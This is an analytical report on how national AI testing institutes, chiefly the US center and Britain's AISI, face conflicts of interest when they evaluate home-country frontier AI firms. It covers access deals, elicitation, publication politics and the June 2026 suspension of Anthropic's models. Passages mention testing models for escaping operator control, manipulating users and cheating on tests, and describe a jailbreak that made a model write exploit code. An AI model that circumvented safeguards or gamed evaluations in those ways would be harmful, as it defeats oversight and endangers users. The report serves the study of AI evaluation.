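# Conflicts of interest when a national institute assesses its own country's leading AI firms

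## What national AI testing institutes do and why their impartiality is in question

A national AI testing institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It checks, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network, escape its operators' control or help someone build a biological weapon. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models, so an institute in one of those countries often tests a home firm, meaning one based in its own country. The government that pays for the test usually also wants the firm to prosper, so readers, especially those abroad, have to decide how far to trust the result.

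### The institutes and their network

The American institute began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, after issuing an executive order on AI in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all AI. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

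Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a task force that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was originally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government has since reorganised its ministries, and by September 2026 the minister for AI had roles in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute started with £100 million of public money and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

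The think tank CFG described several of the other bodies in 2024, in CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*:

- The European Union's AI Office belongs to the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act. CFG found no other institute with regulatory powers.
- Japan placed its institute in a state agency for information technology.
- Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre for digital trust.
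- France relies on a national computer science institute, Inria, and a national testing laboratory, LNE. Its evaluation body now goes by the name INESIA.
- Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for an institute of its own.

These bodies meet in a network that dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The network has no laboratory or inspectors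 of its own. Its members compare methods, and in July 2026 they finished a first guide to good practice, which UK AISI summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST (2026) wrote in February that the US center would use the network's meetings to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

### One evaluation, step by step

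Before an institute can evaluate an unreleased model, it must agree with the developer on access, and the wording of that agreement matters. In mid-2023 Sunak won a promise of "early or priority access" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), his officials did not know what the phrase meant. They first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. Weights are a company's most valuable property, and the companies refused. The British settled for questioning the models through a chat interface on the companies' computers. This raised the concern that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to type in nothing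 classified.

The American agreements came later and are now broader. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda giving the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models could do without them, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

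Once testers have access, they choose what to look for and which tasks will stand in for it. UK AISI's early programme covered chemical, biological and cyber dangers, the ability to act alone over many steps, the ease of "jailbreaking" (talking a model out of its safety training) and the ability to manipulate users. Often the real danger is too sensitive to test directly. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives expert help with the harmless one could do the same for the dangerous one. In their guide, the network's members put defining the objective before choosing the test. The French institute adds that evaluators should know which decision a result will inform before they spend anything on getting it.

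The next step is elicitation, the effort, tools and computing budget that testers spend to draw out what a model can do. A model seldom displays its full ability in answer to a plain question, so testers may rewrite the prompts, give it software tools, let it reason for longer, allow more attempts or train it further on the task. These choices can change the result greatly. In a hypothetical case, a model breaks into a practice network on 5 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. A team that allows one attempt will most likely record a failure, while a team that allows fifty will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Both teams would be reporting truthfully on the same model. The model may therefore be capable of more than a failed test shows, and a reader who does not know what effort, tools and budget the testers used cannot tell how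 reassuring the result is.

Scoring turns the record of the model's work into a result. A program can check the answers to some tasks, but others need an expert or a second model as judge. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model if they set it up differently or use different marking criteria, so the network's guide covers both. Testers must also catch models that cheat, which the US center has published research on. Scores can show how quickly models are improving. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that in UK AISI's testing the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

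The testers then tell the developer what they found, so that it can fix weaknesses if it chooses to. They share a fuller account only within government. In the United States, officials from other agencies may take part in the tests and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the center convenes.

Publication is the last step, and it is optional. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and UK AISI often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property. UK AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release and found no significant new risks, but the public learned of the test only when people with knowledge of it talked to TIME. The British and American institutes did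 publish joint tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude, and reported that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". The American institute thus published an adverse finding (a result that reveals a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard) about an American company, which is evidence against the suspicion that an institute will always shield a home firm.

### Testing without a licence

None of these steps results in a permit. UK AISI can identify dangers but cannot certify a model as safe, and Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out every risk. The law does not require a certificate either. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee points out that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that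 voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) likewise concludes that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill.

American access is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing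 or preclearance. People outside government can check little of it. The NSA director helps set the standard and also judges models against it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap for lacking outside validation. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, consists of further voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

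The US government has other means of stopping a model. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced cyber capabilities. That intervention was separate from the testing arrangements. In the European Union, the AI Office can enforce legal duties on developers, but the AI Act does not require them to get the office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

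### Conflict of interest and bias

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard account of conflict of interest in a 1993 article on medicine, *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*. A professional has a primary interest, which the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. The same person also has secondary interests, such as income or reputation, which are usually legitimate. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on judgment about the primary one. The conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment, so showing actual bias requires separate evidence. Thompson would make rules about the conditions because outsiders can seldom see motives.

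A national institute's primary interest is to report accurately what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The secondary interest is the government's stake in the firm's contribution to economic growth, military strength and standing against rivals. An institute can therefore have a serious conflict of interest even if it has never favoured a home firm. It can also reach a wrong result about a home firm without favouritism, because it lacks time or skill.

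Thompson judged the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway a judgment and how much harm would follow. That likelihood rises with the size of the interest and the professional's discretion. AI testers have much more discretion than a laboratory weighing a steel bar, because they choose the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking scheme, and their institute then decides whether anyone else sees the result.

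Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with individuals. In a typical case from September 2026, Matt Clifford, chair of the British public research funder ARIA, took a lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair. The head of a parliamentary committee called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked whether some conflicts are too large for recusal, in which the person steps aside from the affected decisions. Recusal hardly makes sense when the interest belongs to the government as a whole, because everyone at the institute works for that government.

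### What ordinary laboratories must do

Testing laboratories and inspection bodies in other industries have faced this problem for decades, and two international standards set out the usual ways to handle it. ISO/IEC 17025, which covers laboratories, requires a laboratory to organise itself so that it protects its impartiality and resists commercial, financial and other pressures. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its own and its staff's relationships, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each risk it finds. These risks can come from ownership, governance, shared resources and funding. A laboratory may have an owner with interests, as long as it can show how it has dealt with the risks they create.

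ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, classifies them by independence. In the 2012 edition, a Type A body is a third party, and neither it nor the legal entity it belongs to may design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. A Type B body is a separate, identifiable unit of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation but may serve outside clients if it keeps inspection separate from the other work.

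A ministry's own institute does not fit Type A easily because, although ministries do not build frontier models, Type A also bans buying and using them. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help federal agencies get access to AI cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A presidential memorandum three days later told the security services to work with industry on making the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An institute whose parent government is a customer on that scale is closer to Type B if it reports only to that government, and closer to Type C if it also offers its reports to readers abroad, who could fairly ask to see the separation that Type C demands. Even these fits are loose, because the categories depend on who makes, owns or uses the product and do not cover a parent that owns no part of a firm but has built an industrial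 policy around it. The broader duty in ISO/IEC 17025, to identify each risky relationship and show how one deals with it, suits that case better.

### A reader without testers of its own

Trust in national institutes would matter most to an international body, which would probably have to rely on their reports, at least at first. Governments have not agreed on a worldwide AI agency, although the Commons committee has asked for evidence on Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. The companies refused to give Britain their weights partly because giving one government access would lead to requests from many others, and they would object more strongly to an agency with dozens of member states. The agency would also have to compete for a small pool of specialists whom companies pay more than governments do. It could not easily repeat tests that use classified material,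 and 30 days before release is little time for a second round, so in many cases it would have only a summary of the original tests.

Such an agency can go wrong in two ways. It may believe a lenient report that passes over a danger in a home firm's model, leaving other countries' hospitals and power grids exposed to something a tougher examination would have caught. Or it may dismiss a sound report because of where it came from, a mistake that is easier to overlook but can do as much harm. If the agency dismisses an accurate warning about a foreign rival's model as mere rivalry, the danger remains. If it also ignores accurate reports on home firms, it loses most of what anyone knows about the leading models, and the institutes lose a reason to test carefully or to publish at all. Trusting every report invites the first mistake, and distrusting every report invites the second. To do better,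 the agency needs to know how strong the government's interest was in each case and how much room the testers had to act on it.

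## What a government gains or loses from a report on its own firms

The American government's stake in its AI firms is large enough to appear in the national accounts. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). An earlier estimate put growth at 3.4 percent, with business investment rising at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 percent. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, linked these investment figures to the AI boom.

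AI's contribution is harder to measure, because the national accounts don't report it separately and much of the equipment is imported. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at 2.1 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) also describes a large gross contribution but a smaller net one.

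Household spending also depends on AI, through share prices. Economist Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) attributes consumption growth to stock gains. AI-linked shares made up nearly 45 percent of the S&P 500 in April, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* estimates that a fall of about 7 percent in the index between June and December would be enough to keep real household wealth flat for 2026, which would take about two-thirds of a percentage point off GDP growth.

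A single test report is unlikely to move the market that far, but a government worries that an adverse finding could delay a release, customers could then hold back, and investors could doubt the revenue that has to pay for the data centres. The timing of a report also matters. On 29 October, days before the midterm elections, President Trump pointed to the growth figures and said the country was "doing unbelievably well", according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Officials would have had a reason that week to want bad news about a leading model delayed.

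### Exports, purchases and rivals

Sales of AI services abroad are still small. American exports of computer services, the trade category that includes foreign subscriptions to AI models, ran at about $22 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Knightley, an economist at the bank ING. That figure also covers work such as designing computer systems, so the total for AI alone is lower.

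The administration wants to sell much more American AI abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), it set out to export hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and told the Commerce Department to collect proposals for export packages from industry. The department also approved purchases of advanced Nvidia chips, the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips, by companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It promised in a press release that the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance".

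The US center belongs to the same department. Nearly two-fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. These recommendations include evaluating models and promoting exports. If the center found that an American model was easy to turn against its users, it would report this to a secretary whose other staff were trying to sell that model abroad.

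The government is also a customer of these firms. In the Action Plan, the administration told agencies to give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, and called on the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The center has a part in civilian purchasing through an agreement, listed by NIST, to support the evaluation of models that agencies obtain through USAi, a General Services Administration service. The government benefits from learning about defects before it signs a contract. Once its staff depend on a product, though, it can lose from announcing defects, because doing so shows adversaries where federal systems are weak and shows voters that officials chose badly.

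An adverse report on an American model could lead customers to switch to a Chinese one, as many already have. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that American companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they are cheaper and nearly as good, and that some officials want to restrict them. Such restrictions could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. A harsh evaluation of a Chinese model would make them easier to justify, so the government has a stake in reports on foreign firms as well. Officials disagree about this, however. Those who opposed regulation blocked several earlier proposals, and David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the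 leading American labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

Foreign regulators could also act on a bad report. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. American officials can answer a critical European study by calling it protectionism. They could hardly say that of a report from their own Commerce Department, which makes an American adverse finding especially useful to a regulator in Brussels and especially awkward for Washington. (Britain and China have different firms to protect, and so different stakes.)

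### What the US center is for

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the six tasks Lutnick gave the center when he reorganised it in June 2025. In late November 2026, after another change of name, the list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* was almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the tasks are measurement, some of it for a competitive purpose, and one is advocacy.

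| Task | Measurement or promotion |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Measurement, combined with a service to industry |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Measurement |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Measurement for use in the rivalry |
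| Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' systems | Measurement, but only of foreign systems |
| Develop methods and conduct evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Measurement |
| Represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure US dominance of international standards | Promotion |

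The center's duty to oppose "unnecessary" foreign regulation is hard to reconcile with candid testing. A careful public report that an American model can help an attacker shut down a hospital would be about the best evidence a foreign government could have for regulating that model. An honest official could conclude that a particular rule was necessary, but the list of duties includes no test for deciding this and no order of priority.

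The center is also to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. This is administratively convenient, because a company with an unreleased model needs to know whom to call. It also makes the firms something like the center's clients. The center depends on their voluntary cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and its mandate gives it no comparable relationship with the public or with foreign users.

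Lutnick gave the center both purposes when he said that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while ensuring that systems met national security standards. In its release on DeepSeek, NIST called the center a key element in its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and Lutnick used the occasion to declare that American AI "dominates". The center can still find fault with American systems, and the June 2025 statement also promised to identify vulnerabilities in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad".

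The Action Plan treats foreign and American models differently. It directs the center to study frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". It also directs the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but does not mention publishing those results. Without altering any scores, an official who followed the plan exactly could publish every unfavourable result about a Chinese firm and keep every unfavourable result about an American one inside the government.

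### Why the government also needs the truth

A government needs accurate reports on its own firms for its own use, even though the argument so far suggests that it should want flattering ones. A ministry that puts a model into military planning needs to know when the model fails. The Action Plan warns that frontier systems are poorly understood and hard to predict, which makes them difficult to use where lives are at stake.

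The government also fears attacks. According to the Action Plan, American firms currently lead, so the risks in their frontier models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. If so, a lenient test of an American model also misleads the government about its enemies. If testers understate how well the model can break into networks, the officials who defend those networks will prepare for weaker attacks than they will face.

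A government can also be blamed for a report that misses a danger. If a US government institute found nothing wrong with an American firm's model and criminals then used the model to disable a power grid, officials would have to explain the clean report. The firm would suffer too, and other American AI firms that had nothing to do with the attack probably would as well. The harm from an accurate warning that delayed one company by a month would seem small by comparison.

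The prospect of exports also gives a government some reason to want credible reports. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States cannot credibly lead on international standards without trusted methods of evaluation, and that better measurement would build confidence in American models and help to sell them. The center's reports would no longer help sales if foreign buyers came to see them as advertising.

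The center's work supports this case. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. A government that wanted only good news would have little reason to run these tests, especially on models with their safeguards removed.

A private report on a domestic firm's model meets nearly all of the government's needs. The armed forces can avoid the model's weaknesses, the firm can fix them and network defenders can prepare, all without anyone abroad learning of the finding. Once the firm and the relevant agencies know about a finding, a government that considers only its own interests publishes it if the extra benefit to itself outweighs the harm from lost sales, nervous investors, foreign regulation and hints to attackers. That benefit is usually small because private warnings have already secured most of what the government wanted.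 Much of the remaining benefit of publishing goes to foreigners, such as a hospital in Kenya deciding whether to use the model.

Publishing a flaw does the most harm while the flaw is still open. Once the firm has repaired it, the same finding does less harm and can even reflect well on both the firm and the institute. Such a government would therefore probably test its firms quite hard, tell them and its own agencies what it found, and publish late or not at all. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes roughly this behavior, reporting that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments while testing continued. Legitimate secrecy about cyberattacks could lead to the same behavior, so the behavior alone does not prove that anyone was protecting a firm.

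A government that publishes honest reports builds a reputation that raises b, as the Federation of American Scientists' argument implies, but this takes years, while an embarrassing report hurts whoever is in office the week it comes out. The government's private knowledge may also be incomplete. After a disaster, a written warning that officials ignored would damage them more than no warning at all, so a nervous official may prefer that nobody runs the test. Still, the government's need for truth is a good reason to think that its private picture of its firms is more accurate than its public one. A reader abroad sees only the public picture, and so can infer less from the absence of a published adverse finding than someone inside the government could.

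### The blocking and release of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced an American company to withdraw its best models, and eighteen days later it let the company restore them. The episode is hard to explain as simple favouritism towards home firms.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

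Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round the safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after the government learned of this, Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

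The legal basis for the licence requirement was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had not previously treated access to an AI model as an export, and had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. The firm found that reports of the models' offensive abilities gave a factual basis for worry about foreign military intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

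Anthropic disputed the danger itself, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted shortly after the shutdown that the government had not published the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not compare Anthropic's result with the government's evidence.

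On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and significant computing power for government testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called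 the result a "fragile truce".

The department may have acted against a home firm because officials were frightened by a report of a jailbreak in a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and used the quickest legal tool they had. Another possibility is that they were hostile to Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting it. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher from the leadership of the US center after four days, which it attributes partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, as DW reported, which makes it less likely that Anthropic alone was the target. Still, OpenAI received a request before a full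 launch, while Anthropic received an order that took its products away from existing customers.

The testers seem to have had little to do with either decision. The US center had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

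The public knows the center's opinion only from a summary by Anthropic, issued on the day the controls ended. Anthropic reported that the center's researchers had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the researchers' praise for the new safeguards suited the department, which was about to release the models. But they also praised the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness was the reason for the shutdown. This is some evidence that they said what they believed, because that praise did not suit the department.

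If the center had published a report on Fable on 12 June, evidence of weak safeguards would have been useful to its superiors, but by 30 June they had a use for evidence of strong ones, even though the firm, the institute and the department were the same. A government's stake is mostly in its AI industry as a whole, and it can punish one company while others take over the customers. A reader who always discounted good news about home firms would therefore sometimes correct in the wrong direction. The reader would have to know how the government regarded that particular firm at the time of the testing.

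## Who controls the institute and its access to models

A government's attitude to a firm can affect a test result only through the people who run and pay for the testing. In the United States, the Commerce Department chooses the center's head and writes the rules that protect its findings. Congress and the executive branch fund it, and the firms decide whether it sees their unreleased models. Testers who know that a harsh report could threaten the center's leadership, funding or access to models may soften their wording or run a smaller test without being told to.

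### Appointing and dismissing the head

Congress has never written the center's duties into law, so its head has no fixed term. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, negotiated the early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days in April 2026. The Commerce Department said it was still completing the paperwork for Burns when it decided to "move in a different direction" and chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out over ties to Anthropic. On either account, Burns left too soon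 to have published anything, so a test result is very unlikely to have been the reason.

Fall left after three months. The department confirmed the resignation on 20 July, and an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In April, however, the department's spokesman had introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership Fall would bring. Some accounts call the departure a dismissal. In an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the panel's senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, wrote that Fall had resigned, but also cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Resignation is better supported, since the department confirmed it and Khanna's letter also uses the word, but no published evidence settles whether Fall resigned under pressure.

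Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who became director of NIST on 30 June, has been acting director since then. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but still had not done so in early November.

A head can soften a report without changing the data, by deciding whether two successes in fifty attempts belong in the first paragraph or in an appendix, and whether a result is ready for release. A head whose predecessor lasted four days has a reason to be careful with those decisions. NIST's other programmes depend on the same secretary, so a quarrel over one AI report could do Raman more harm than it would do a director with nothing else to protect. But Raman would still have the larger job after losing the acting title.

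Whether staff feel pressure to be lenient or harsh also depends on the firm. If they believe Burns lost the post because of Anthropic, they have learned that seeming friendly to Anthropic is dangerous. That would make them harder on Anthropic but give them no reason to be hard on the other home firms.

### The budget

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets disagree. ABC News reports that UK AISI gets about eight times as much as the US center, while Transformer reports almost six times as much. Most of the difference comes from how they counted the American money. ABC News used the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year. Transformer used about $15 million, because it added half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that the center is spending over two years. Because the loan is temporary, the ratio of eight is the better guide to the center's regular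 income, though the ratio of six better reflects what it can spend this year.

The center will lose about a third of this year's funding when the loan runs out unless someone replaces the money, so its managers have a reason to avoid annoying the officials who could do so. A small budget also affects results more directly. It pays for fewer attempts at each task, which makes the report more reassuring, so a minister who wanted that outcome could get it by leaving the budget unchanged.

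The documents that developers publish with their models provide slight evidence of this. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US center found, according to Transformer. UK AISI has more than three times the staff, so funding may explain the difference. But the companies write these documents themselves, and some of the center's findings may be classified, so the count is a poor measure of either institute's work.

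An underfunded institute also depends on the firms. Anthropic has promised computing power and staff time for government testing, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money. Testers who rely on a company for equipment or for help in Congress have something to lose by offending it, even if the company sincerely wants better tests.

Job security matters for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation when the administration was preparing layoffs in early 2025. Federal agencies can easily dismiss new employees during probation, which lasts about a year.

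### Reporting to the White House

Formally, the center's head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office as well. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics told the AP that somebody might now alter or mute findings to please the industry. The story contains no example of this.

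It does not name the office either. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House replied with a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Four officials lead the force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Nothing public shows that the center reports to the force.

It would matter which office comments on the institute's draft reports. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person continuing David Sacks's work inside the White House, including the effort to override state AI laws. During the dispute over Fable, Baasch pressed for terms more favourable to industry. At about the same time, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was holding technical meetings. If a draft report covered a model's hacking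 ability, an economic adviser would probably worry about lost sales and a cyber official about unprepared networks, so the two could send back opposite comments.

Officials can delay and soften findings by commenting on drafts, without giving any instruction. An official might ask whether the word "severe" is justified, then ask for one more test run, then suggest waiting until the company has fixed the problem. Each request is reasonable, and a conscientious tester would agree to all of them. If officials raise ten such questions about adverse drafts and none about favourable ones, adverse findings will come out later and with more qualifications, even though everyone involved has been honest. An informal reporting line makes this hard to detect, because a telephone call leaves less evidence for Congress or an inspector general to find than a written order does.

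### The scientific integrity policy

Until August 2026, the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy required that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". On 19 August the department issued a revised policy without those words, as NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) reported. The department also dropped a ban on interfering in scientific work without scientific justification, and a commitment to independent review of methods where appropriate.

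The change probably had nothing to do with AI. It came a day after the Census Bureau, another Commerce agency, published a disputed report on voting by non-citizens. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR that the department might have been changing its policy to match its conduct.

The revised policy nevertheless covers the US center. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) applies to everyone who does or manages science in the department's bureaus and offices, including political appointees. It defines science to include engineering and "evaluation science". The center is part of NIST, a Commerce bureau, and its testing of AI models fits that definition.

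The policy still offers some protection. It prohibits fabrication and falsification, and falsification includes omitting data so that the research record misrepresents the work. It also requires honesty, objectivity and transparency. An official who changed a score would therefore still break the rules. Withholding an accurate report until after an election used to break an explicit rule, but a tester who objected to this today would have to argue that the delay violated the general duty of transparency.

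NIST had a stricter order of its own, *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024). It says political appointees may set research priorities but should not use them to suppress findings that affect "individual, corporate or other interests", which nearly describes an adverse finding about a home firm. It also forbids unreasonable delay in clearing results for release. It is uncertain whether the order still protects anyone, because the revised department policy lets a bureau keep its own rules only if they do not conflict with the department's or supersede them. A stricter rule need not conflict, since staff can obey both, but the department's scientific integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, is responsible for making sure that the two agree.

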